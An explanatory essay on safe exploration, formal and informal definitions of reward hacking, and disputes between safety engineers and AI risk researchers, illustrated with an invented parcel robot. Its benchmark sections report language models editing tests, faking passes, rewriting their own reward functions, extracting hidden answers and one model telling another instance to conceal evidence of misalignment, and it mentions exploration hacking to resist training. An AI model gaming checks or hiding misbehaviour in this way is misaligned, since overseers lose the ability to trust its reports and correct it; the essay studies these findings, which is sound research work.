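A reinforcement learning agent explores by trying actions of unknown value, where an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. One simple method is to pick a random action now and then. If the parcel robot did so at 5 percent of its steps, with ten steps a second, it would issue 30 random commands a minute. Over thousands of deliveries, it might learn that braking late earns more reward in the east aisle, which is dry, without ever estimating the grip. That may be enough, but if the company moves the dock, the agent may have to learn its values again, while an engineer's measurement of the grip would still be correct.

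AI risk researchers also use the term "exploration hacking", which means that a model resists being changed by training by avoiding exploration during it.

### Trying things without lasting harm

An agent that explores by issuing thirty random commands a minute could hurt someone standing nearby. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call exploration and safety "conflicting concepts". They say safe exploration aims to collect varied data from which the agent can learn its final policy, without giving up safety during collection.

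Researchers differ on what safe exploration rules out. Moldovan and Abbeel asked that the agent always be likely to find its way back. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, where a single trial does the damage. In both cases, no trial should cause irreparable harm. Scraping a robot's bumper may be acceptable when learning how it brakes, but breaking a person's hip is not.

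The symbol δ can also mislead readers. In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of a δ-safe policy, a larger δ is stricter. Gu and colleagues describe another method by the same two researchers in which a larger δ gives more weight to reward and less to safety. An agent with δ = 1 ignores safety, and one with δ = 0 takes full account of the risk.

The parcel robot can learn the floor's grip safely if it starts slowly. On a patch of oil, it needs 4 metres to stop from full speed but only 25 centimetres from 0.5 m/s. From that lower speed, it needs about 12 centimetres on a wet floor and about 6 on a dry one. Half a metre of empty floor is enough for the test on any of the three surfaces, and the distances differ enough to tell them apart. Rubber can grip a wet floor less well at higher speed, so a careful engineer would raise the speed in stages and use each result, with a margin, to set the empty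 space for the next test.

This plan depends on knowing in advance that slower is safer and that the grip is no worse than on oil. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has no reason to think any first action safer than another, so no algorithm can make its exploration safe from the first step. Gu and colleagues therefore list methods that use outside knowledge during exploration, and a control theorist would supply that knowledge as a model. The two fields disagree partly about how much knowledge a method can assume and still count as learning.

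Researchers compare safe exploration methods mostly in simulation, where mistakes do no harm and can all be counted. Gu and colleagues list several benchmarks, including AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles, and OpenAI's Safety Gym. One gridworld puts the agent on an island, where it has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. Safety Gym records safety violations throughout training as well as those of the finished policy. In both benchmarks, the designers decided in advance what the agent must not do. A good score shows that an agent avoids known hazards while it learns, but it is little evidence about how the agent would handle hazards the designers didn't list.

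### Five meanings of "reward hacking"

Exploration sometimes turns up unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward. The parcel robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it scans at the dock, so it earns 30 in an hour by making 30 deliveries. By chance, it backs away from the scanner and approaches again with the same parcel, and the scanner counts the parcel twice. The robot can earn 900 an hour by repeating this every 4 seconds. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the robot soon does nothing else.

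Most researchers would call this reward hacking, but the phrase can also suggest something the engineer does. Someone who trains robots spends a lot of time adjusting the reward by hand, adding a little for progress and subtracting a little for bumps until the robot moves sensibly, and might well call the result a hack. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this work "reward engineering" and point out that it often fails to prevent reward hacking. Reward engineering can even cause reward hacking. If the engineer adds 0.1 for every metre the robot moves towards the dock and forgets to subtract anything for moving away, a robot that shuttles back and forth at 2 m/s earns up to 360 an hour without delivering a parcel.

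A policy can also exploit faulty physics in a simulator. Suppose the simulator treats the robot as a single point and checks for collisions ten times a second. At 2 m/s the point moves 20 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a shelf panel 10 centimetres thick without registering a collision. The robot learns to deliver parcels by driving through the shelves. The reward may be exactly right, because the company does want parcels at the dock, and no change to it will repair the physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour by AI and separates cases where a system games its training signal from cases where it breaks the intended limits of its environment.

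The rescanning robot breaks nothing, and it satisfies its literal objective of scanning parcels. Similarly, in a well-known example from a racing game, a boat learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of following the course. Researchers often call this behavior **specification gaming**.

In **reward tampering**, the system alters the reward signal itself. A robot with access to its own memory could write 900 into the counter and stay parked. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between it and gaming somewhat imprecise. They mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned model that scored it. One could say the robot either gamed the score or tampered with the sensor.

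Evidence that language models will tamper with their reward functions is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 percent of cases, although nobody had trained them to. Further training reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The paper calls the finding concerning but notes that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

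The last meaning applies to a language model agent that is given written instructions and breaks them to pass a test. Unlike the rescanning robot, which has only the score to indicate what its designers wanted, a coding agent can read "do not modify the tests" and may restate the rule before breaking it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports an earlier finding by METR that models showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. It is less clear whether to call this "knowing". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, but many presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. A stated rationale may also not reflect what produced the behaviour.

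Writers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule, even after training. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and treats specification gaming as the broader category. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats specification gaming as a synonym for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

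### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when optimising a stand-in for an objective could lead to worse behaviour. They call the stand-in the **proxy reward** and the designer's real objective the **true reward**. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the expected totals of two reward functions. The two functions are **hackable** if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

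so that switching from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other. In the warehouse, *J*₁ counts scans in an hour and *J*₂ counts parcels delivered. The honest policy scores 30 on both, while the rescanning policy scores 900 scans and 1 delivery, so the pair is hackable. If no two policies disagree in this way, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair of reward functions is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms earns more reward and leaves the owner worse off. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which would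 be worth more to the owner.

Even the harmless proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The first earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The second averages 0.5 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same holds when only near-optimal policies are allowed. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but a learning robot does not choose from such a list.

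The result means that almost any proxy is hackable, so knowing that a particular one is hackable is not very informative. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It ignores the size of the loss, so a reward that counts only deliveries is hackable if the owner also cares very slightly about electricity. They suggest ignoring differences in true reward below some threshold. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. There is no need to worry that training will find such a policy. Hackability also means only that hacking is possible for a pair of rewards, and does not guarantee that it will happen.

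Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking that depends on a **base policy**, the behaviour that the designer had in mind. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. The number of scans is a reasonable proxy because ordinary robots scan each parcel once, and those that scan the most also deliver the most. The rescanning robot is reward hacking because it delivers 1 parcel, while the base policy delivers 30.

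Laidlaw and colleagues' new definition excludes some cases that an engineer would still want to fix. Suppose a robot finds a better route, delivers 32 parcels in an hour and scans each of them twice, earning a reward of 64. Under this definition, this isn't reward hacking because the company is better off than before, even though the robot wastes 4 seconds on every parcel.

Their definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a policy for spending its time in different states from the base policy. A robot working as intended spends about 4 seconds of every 2 minutes at the scanner. The rescanning robot spends the whole hour there, so its penalty would be large. But such a penalty also discourages improvements that differ from past behaviour, such as a much better route.

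Both definitions assume there is a true reward to compare with. That reward is easy enough to write down for parcels, but nobody has done so for a language model that has to give good advice, and people would disagree if someone tried.

### Coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Cheating is hard to measure in coding because an honest solution and a dishonest one can both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes short algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, then changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, two tests require different results from the same input. The models are instructed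 to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass must come from a shortcut.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54 percent of the conflicting ones, and 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the result needed to pass, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

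The prompt's wording greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and in 1 percent under one that told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. The strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where the model still cheated in 54 percent of cases under a prompt of that kind. Letting the model hand the task back to a person reduced that rate to 9 percent.

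These figures come from tasks that have no honest solution, so they do not show that GPT-5 cheats half the time in general. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a model that passed was still obeying one of its two instructions. The results under the strict prompt are better evidence of cheating, because the instructions mentioned an honest alternative that the model could have taken. In Thaman's benchmark, where honest solutions exist, the rates for 13 models ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent.

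Other results vary just as widely. *Every Model Cheats* cites earlier METR measurements of reward hacking, which were 0.7 percent on general tasks and over 30 percent on research engineering. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against combining such figures into one rate. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

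### One measurement under three definitions of success

The choice of what counts as cheating can make a measurement of ability many times larger or smaller. METR rates AI systems by their 50 percent **time horizon**. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time people need for tasks the system completes half the time, not how long the system can keep running.

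In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of this than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

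| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. As an invented example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 100 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if one discards the cheating attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon exceeds 100 hours only in the last case, because only that rate is above one half.

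Leaving the attempts out removes more evidence from some tasks than from others. METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures treats a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved the same as one that could not have solved it. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding a hidden answer, which is no use to a customer whose problem doesn't have one.

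METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The lowest figure, despite its wide interval, is the most useful for a customer who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed. The table doesn't show what the model could do with an honest effort.

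### A bug to fix or a warning

An engineer who finds the parcel robot rescanning will probably be amused, make the scanner count each parcel once, and retrain the robot. The mistake was in the reward, and the policy did what training selected it to do. An AI risk researcher may see the same robot as a small example of a worse problem, an optimiser that exploits whatever its designers overlooked. Dharna and colleagues allow for both reactions, writing that a mismatch of this kind might be merely inconvenient in a home but becomes alarming as AI systems spread to more critical uses.

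The engineer is right about the robot. Anyone who counts the parcels at the dock can see that something is wrong, and the correction removes the behaviour. The robot may find another loophole in the next round of training, but it won't search for one after training stops. It also can't hide the trick. Calling it deceptive would imply that it knows what its designers want, which it doesn't.

Similar repairs partly work for language models. Thaman tightened the test environment, for example by removing the agents' access to files they did not need, and the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without a significant loss of task success. But on harder versions of the tasks, with the original loopholes still open, the rate rose for all 13 models. Two models that had never exploited the standard tasks did so in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the hard ones. The samples are small and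 neither increase is significant by itself, but a rise in every model is harder to dismiss. A developer who tests only on easy tasks could wrongly conclude that a model doesn't cheat, because it may do so only when the tasks are harder.

The risk researcher's case is stronger when reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks a model was trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. In every pair, the trained model exploited its scoring rule more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks, which resemble the training, but exploitation also increased on other tasks. In one of these, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link to rate it, but can raise its score by not sending the link to angry customers. Fixing the loopholes in a coding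 environment would not obviously stop a model from doing that.

Past good behaviour is also weak evidence here. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The parcel robot would show the same pattern. Early in training, more scans do mean more deliveries, and a manager who looked only at those weeks would trust the scan count. In the warehouse, that mistake would leave an afternoon's parcels undelivered. If a company relied on a score to judge an agent that controls a power station, or one that writes the tests for its successor, it might not have a separate measure to check the score against.

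The difficulty is greatest when a system can conceal what it does. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. A month without rescanning means that the parcel robot's repair worked, but a month without detected cheating by a model that can recognise a test could mean either that the repair worked or that the developers have trained the model to cheat where they don't look. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

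## Misunderstandings and unfair dismissals on record

An engineer who repairs the parcel robot's scanner and a risk researcher who worries about what the rescanning could lead to may each think the other careless. People in these communities have written down some judgements of this kind. The most authoritative comes from the National Academies committee, which found in 2025 that machine learning and safety engineering "have different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled" if machine learning is to fulfil its promise in safety-critical machines. The committee calls this its report's most important finding.

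The committee also writes that machine learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks", and that people have therefore deployed systems in public without ensuring that they are safe. The committee calls a system safe if its risk is below the level society tolerates. A researcher who reports that a detector is 97 percent accurate hasn't shown that it is safe in this sense, and may not have claimed that it is.

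The committee attributes part of the trouble to machine learning researchers' habit of seeking methods that work in many environments. The training and test data define those environments only implicitly. Suppose the parcel robot's detector learned to recognise people from millions of varied photographs. Its developers would count the variety as an achievement. A safety engineer would ask whether the photographs include a worker lying on the floor of a dim aisle, and the developers might not know.

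The committee objects to unproven systems on public roads, and it would still object if everyone said "accuracy" for the detector's score and kept "safe" for tolerable risk. But its accusation is too broad. A researcher decides whether to publish a new detector, and a company decides separately whether to put it into a car. The committee makes the accusation without naming any researcher, company or product.

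The committee reports that people who work on safety-critical systems are, in turn, sceptical of AI models, and that some standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. They have reason to be sceptical, because engineers normally check software against a specification, and a learned detector has no specification of what a person looks like. A ban is harder to defend where a conventional safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact, would limit the harm from the detector's mistakes.

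### Self-driving cars and "crazy safety stuff"

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger uses self-driving cars as shorthand for the work that diluted the term "AI safety". His complaint is about the label. He wants readers to know when work is about human extinction, which the phrase "existential safety" makes clear. An engineer who has spent years on automatic braking could still easily take offence, because safety in that job means fewer pedestrian deaths.

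Andrew Critch, who wrote the 2020 report on existential safety with Krueger, makes the same distinction. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he uses "AI safety" for the whole range of risks, from self-driving cars to superintelligent machines. With these definitions, nobody has to deny that the braking engineer works on safety. Krueger and the engineer may still disagree about priorities. Krueger thinks that AI capable of ending humanity may arrive within the next few years. The engineer may doubt that, or accept it and still prefer work that will save lives this year.

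The unnamed researcher who told Krueger that they did alignment and not "crazy safety stuff" was dismissive in the opposite direction. The researcher probably meant worries about extinction by "safety", and perhaps getting models to follow instructions by "alignment". This single remark doesn't show whether the researcher thinks extinction far-fetched, and so disagrees with Krueger about the future, or only wanted to avoid an embarrassing label, in which case the two may not disagree at all.

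Such anecdotes are also poor evidence of how common an attitude is, because people remember and repeat the striking remarks. If someone discusses work with 200 colleagues in a year and one in a hundred says something dismissive, other people will hear about those two conversations and not the other 198. Krueger himself concludes that the confusing uses of "AI safety" have not harmed the discussion too much.

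Krueger is more concerned about politics. He says the Trump administration and technology companies have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models paid a lot of attention to racial and gender bias. If he is right, the shared term does damage, since someone who dislikes how a chatbot talks may reject a warning about weapons when both are called "AI safety". Krueger says he isn't sure how well the tactic has worked.

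Some people who work on alignment dislike the word "safety" for other reasons. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can), explains why its author objects to being called an "AI safety" researcher. According to the post, people often take the phrase to mean that a safe but useless machine would count as success, or that no risk is ever acceptable.

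The first reading fits Lamport's definition of safety, which an idle robot satisfies. The second would surprise a safety engineer. The National Academies committee calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe, and says every system carries some risk. An engineer and an alignment researcher who both reject "never take a risk" may therefore agree more than their terminology suggests.

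### Several decades of robots that hit people

The Physical AI Safety Institute is a new non-profit that studies robot foundation models, the large general models that turn language and images into robot actions. Its white paper *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) says that for several decades the primary danger from robots "has been the simple failure of collision detection systems".

A roboticist would find this sentence careless. Collision detection usually means noticing that a robot has touched something or is about to. The parcel robot can hurt people even when its collision detection works perfectly, for example if a brake jams, the floor is wet or a heavy box slides off the top. Functional safety engineers routinely analyse such cases, and the sentence makes their work sound like tuning one sensor.

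The rest of the white paper is fairer. It describes the robotics literature on safety as "rich", expresses hope of adapting some of its methods, and acknowledges comments from the control theorist Claire Tomlin. It claims, more carefully, that this literature deals almost entirely with narrow tasks for which safety is easy to define, such as not hitting anyone who enters a factory robot's workspace. That claim leaves out much of functional safety engineering, but it reasonably describes many proofs about robot motion.

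A larger difference is which failures the institute wants to study. It reports that robot foundation models typically succeed in about 80 to 90 percent of attempts in controlled tests. Failures could include breaking something or hitting a person. The institute leaves these failures out because it reasons that developers must fix them to have a product to sell. It focuses on robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm.

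A functional safety engineer would start with the failures that the institute sets aside. Customers will refuse a robot that drops every tenth parcel, but they may buy one that breaks a worker's hip once in 200,000 hours, especially if the worker isn't the customer. The institute partly accepts this, since it also says that robotics companies will not automatically deal with safety and points to harms that chatbot companies failed to prevent.

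The institute's funding figures depend on the same choice. It says that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build these models and that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". If that count leaves out what robot makers spend on brakes, force limits and certification, the comparison understates spending on protecting people from these robots.

The institute mainly criticizes AI safety researchers, who in its view assume that dangerous AI will look like a chatbot. It cites an experiment in which the language model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave the pictures to a user who asked for them. According to the institute, the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The result also matters to roboticists, because a developer may call a model "safe" after testing it only on text.

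Even if the institute withdrew the sentence about collision detection, it would still expect robots to become capable enough for a bad goal to matter, and some roboticists would still doubt that. The white paper concedes that, for now, a leading AI system could more easily persuade people to do something physical than make a robot do it. Whether that changes soon depends on how robots develop.

### Critch's scores

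In his 2020 post, Critch also scored each of ten research areas out of 10 for how much contributing to it would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He called these scores "entirely subjective". He gave each area a second score for how much someone worried about extinction could learn from it.

| Research area | What it studies | Helps existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
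| Accountability | How to hold AI and its makers to account | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | How to make a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can help groups to decide | 7 | 7 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
| Fairness | How to make a model's decisions fair | 6 | 5 |
| Side-effect minimization | How to avoid unintended effects of a task | 4 | 4 |
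| Agent foundations | What agents and decisions are, in theory | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several agents learn together | 2 | 6 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | How to cope with changed conditions | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | How to learn what people want | 1 | 4 |

Critch gave preference learning, which belongs to alignment research, the same score of 1 as robustness, and added that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety. He published this on a forum devoted to alignment and hoped that nobody would be too offended. A control theorist who has worked on robustness for thirty years might take the 1 as contempt from someone who only cares about superintelligence, but the other scores don't fit that reading.

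Critch thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers moved into human-robot interaction, because the work would make them think more often about real people and their vulnerabilities. Robots also have to deal with more possible states and actions than the people around them can consciously track. Critch expected society to face the same difficulty with advanced AI, and considered many AI researchers outside robotics "mostly blind" to it.

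The low score for robustness is based on the economic argument that companies will pay for the research anyway, because they need their systems to be robust in order to sell them. Critch expects additional research mostly to lead companies to release their systems sooner.

Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment on Critch's post. He suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when the combination is good enough. The two assumptions lead to different results for the parcel robot. Suppose its reliability is now 2 points and its speed 4, and both rise by a point a year. A research result then adds 2 points to reliability.

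| The company releases the robot when | Without the result | With the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 4 (Critch) | In 2 years, with reliability 4 | Now, with reliability 4 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 (Christiano) | In 2 years, with reliability 4 | In 1 year, with reliability 5 |

Customers get the robot sooner whether Critch or Christiano is right, but Critch's view implies that it is no safer on the day of release, while Christiano's implies that it is more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in release decisions that it can be treated as roughly the only factor. This is plausible where a safety standard sets a minimum and nobody considers safety beyond it, but Christiano's assumption fits better where a warehouse compares the injury records of rival robots.

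Critch's own arithmetic also suggests that robustness matters more than his score of 1 implies. He imagined people performing an AI-related operation a million times. To be only 55 percent sure that all million are safe, one has to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each. He asked how anyone could be that sure after a thousand safe trials in a controlled setting if the setting keeps changing, and called this a special case of the robustness problem. He counted the point towards the field's educational value. Christiano saw this question as the basic aim of robustness research and could not see why Critch rated the research so low.

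Christiano and Critch use "robustness" in the same sense. Christiano suspected that most of the unusual opinions in Critch's post came from unusual numerical estimates of the various risks, and Critch's replies support this. Critch wrote that problems other than individual systems with the wrong goals made up the largest share of his probability of existential catastrophe. He was more worried about many AI systems and organisations interacting in ways that nobody can follow. A researcher who shares Christiano's estimates will find the post's scores unfair however carefully Critch defines his terms.

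### "Too soon to think about"

Researchers concerned with extinction often say that AI scientists once dismissed the subject as premature. In a note to the same post, Critch recalls hearing a 2011 presentation by Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher. He came away convinced that deep learning would take off and require a lot of alignment work, which he says was contrary to Ng's opinion. He also recalls unnamed AI researchers calling alignment "too soon to think about".

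This is weak evidence about Ng. Critch was writing nine years after the event, did not quote Ng, and recalled it to show that his own worries had been right before. The note doesn't show what Ng thought in 2020, let alone what he thinks now. It also doesn't show that anyone misunderstood a word, because someone can know what "alignment" means, expect dangerous systems to be decades away, and conclude that other work is more urgent.

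Critch then makes the same complaint about alignment researchers. He wanted more work on what he called "AI civility", which concerns how AI systems fit into society, but thought many alignment researchers considered it redundant or "too soon to think about".

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

The harshest accusation against AI risk research comes from safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" in the engineering sense and accuse "AI technologists" of **safety revisionism**, which means replacing established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives that make it easier to adopt AI for military use. They mainly accuse AI companies, but also organisations focused on "AI safety".

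The charge that AI companies revised the meaning of "safety" is weak. Yampolskiy used "AI safety" for the dangers of very intelligent machines in 2013, years before companies offered language models to armies, and a second meaning does not in itself revise the first. The charge is stronger for technical terms that AI companies took from engineers, such as "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to get harmful output from a model. A military buyer who reads that a system has passed red-teaming might wrongly assume that someone has tested the whole organisation's defences.

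Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for managing dangerous abilities in its models, for describing a target that the developer sets on the basis of a safety case. They argue that society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and a risk analysis should then turn that decision into a target. The safety case should come last, as evidence that the system meets the target.

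Suppose people will tolerate one serious injury from a parcel robot in ten million hours of operation, and someone needs the stop button to prevent such an injury once in ten thousand hours. The button may then fail at most once in a thousand presses. This is the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in Khlaaf and Myers West's table of safety integrity levels. The safety case has to show that the button meets this limit. If the people writing it could also set the limit, they could choose whatever failure rate the button already has.

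Safety engineering does not always separate these steps either. Under UL 4600, for instance, the people who write the safety case also define acceptable risk. So Khlaaf and Myers West are comparing AI companies with best practice in safety engineering, and some of the faults they find in those companies also occur in the driverless car industry.

The deeper disagreement is over who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about one death a year for every 10,000 people, a level he thought people normally accept in everyday life. He also held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept. By this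 standard, an AI company that sets its own limits for a military system, whatever terms it uses for them, is making a decision that belongs to the public.

AI risk researchers could also object to being grouped with companies that sell to the military. Khlaaf and Myers West say that "AI safety" proponents are using fears of extinction and of an arms race with China to speed up the adoption of AI in defence. This may be true of such companies, but it is unfair to Critch, who gave alignment research a low score partly because it could speed up deployment and leave less time for international treaties. He and his critics disagree about how likely extinction is, but they have similar worries about faster deployment.

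Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West object, for example, to the claim that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, because nobody has defined "undermine" precisely or said how often would be too often. It is fair to ask for both a definition and a threshold. But people who think such behaviour is likely will want to test for it before anyone has agreed on a threshold, while those who think it is speculative will see the tests as a distraction.

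Khlaaf and Myers West cite a speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that it would be won by building things such as reliable power plants. They point out that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, and they blame talk about alignment and speculative capabilities for separating "safety" from its history in engineering. Vance may have meant something else, such as regulation of chatbots, in which case he was not dismissing safety engineers. Safety engineers could still lose support if officials associate "safety" only with delay.

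### A grant programme and two centres

Confusion over these terms matters more when funding or careers depend on them. The US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Under its call for proposals, safety requires systems to be robust to extreme events and people to monitor them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior".

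Control theorists and AI risk researchers could both think this call was meant for them. A control theorist might count a gust of wind that tips a drone as an extreme event, while an AI risk researcher might count a model that hides what it is doing as unsafe behaviour. The projects that ExecutiveGov lists seem closer to control and safe reinforcement learning. One uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the whole range of rewards it might get, including rare bad ones, rather than just the average. Another uses a written specification to guide a robot that learns from what it perceives.

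Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme and classed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It described the purpose as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, which is a fair description of these projects, though a donor who cares only about catastrophe might conclude that the money went to the wrong people. Nothing in the funders' descriptions suggests that either side misunderstood the other. They may have expected methods for present systems to help with later ones.

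Under the same heading, Open Philanthropy recommended $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The committee's 2025 report covers the same subject, though this grant may not have helped pay for it. The recommendation shows a funder worried about advanced AI supporting work on ordinary safety-critical machines, which is evidence against the idea that people with such worries consider that work worthless.

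Two American organisations have almost the same name. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a university centre whose research areas include formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. Its *Affiliates Program* lists faculty including Clark Barrett, who works on verifying software and hardware, and Emma Brunskill, who works on safe reinforcement learning. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco that aims to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. It does research, trains new researchers and argues for safety standards.

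A student who wants to prove that a parcel robot will always stop in time would probably be happier at Stanford, and one who wants to prevent the malicious use of AI might prefer the San Francisco organisation. The two overlap, since the Stanford centre also lists alignment with human values among its aims. Their similar names are not evidence that anyone has applied to the wrong one, and a few minutes on either website would usually prevent that mistake.

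## Shared problems under different names

Two fields sometimes work on much the same problem but use such different terms that a search for one field's terms misses the other's work. Five pairs of terms look like cases of this. In each case the problems do overlap, but they also differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to borrow a method from the other field.

### Insufficient specifications and misspecified rewards

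A machine can do exactly what people told it to do and still be dangerous. ISO 21448 calls this an insufficiency of specification when a car's written requirements are missing one that it needed. In reinforcement learning, researchers say the reward is misspecified if it doesn't express what the designer wants.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They studied 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 had fully described the problem it set the learning system, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors. They then applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions.

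One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher score to the drive that ends in a crash.

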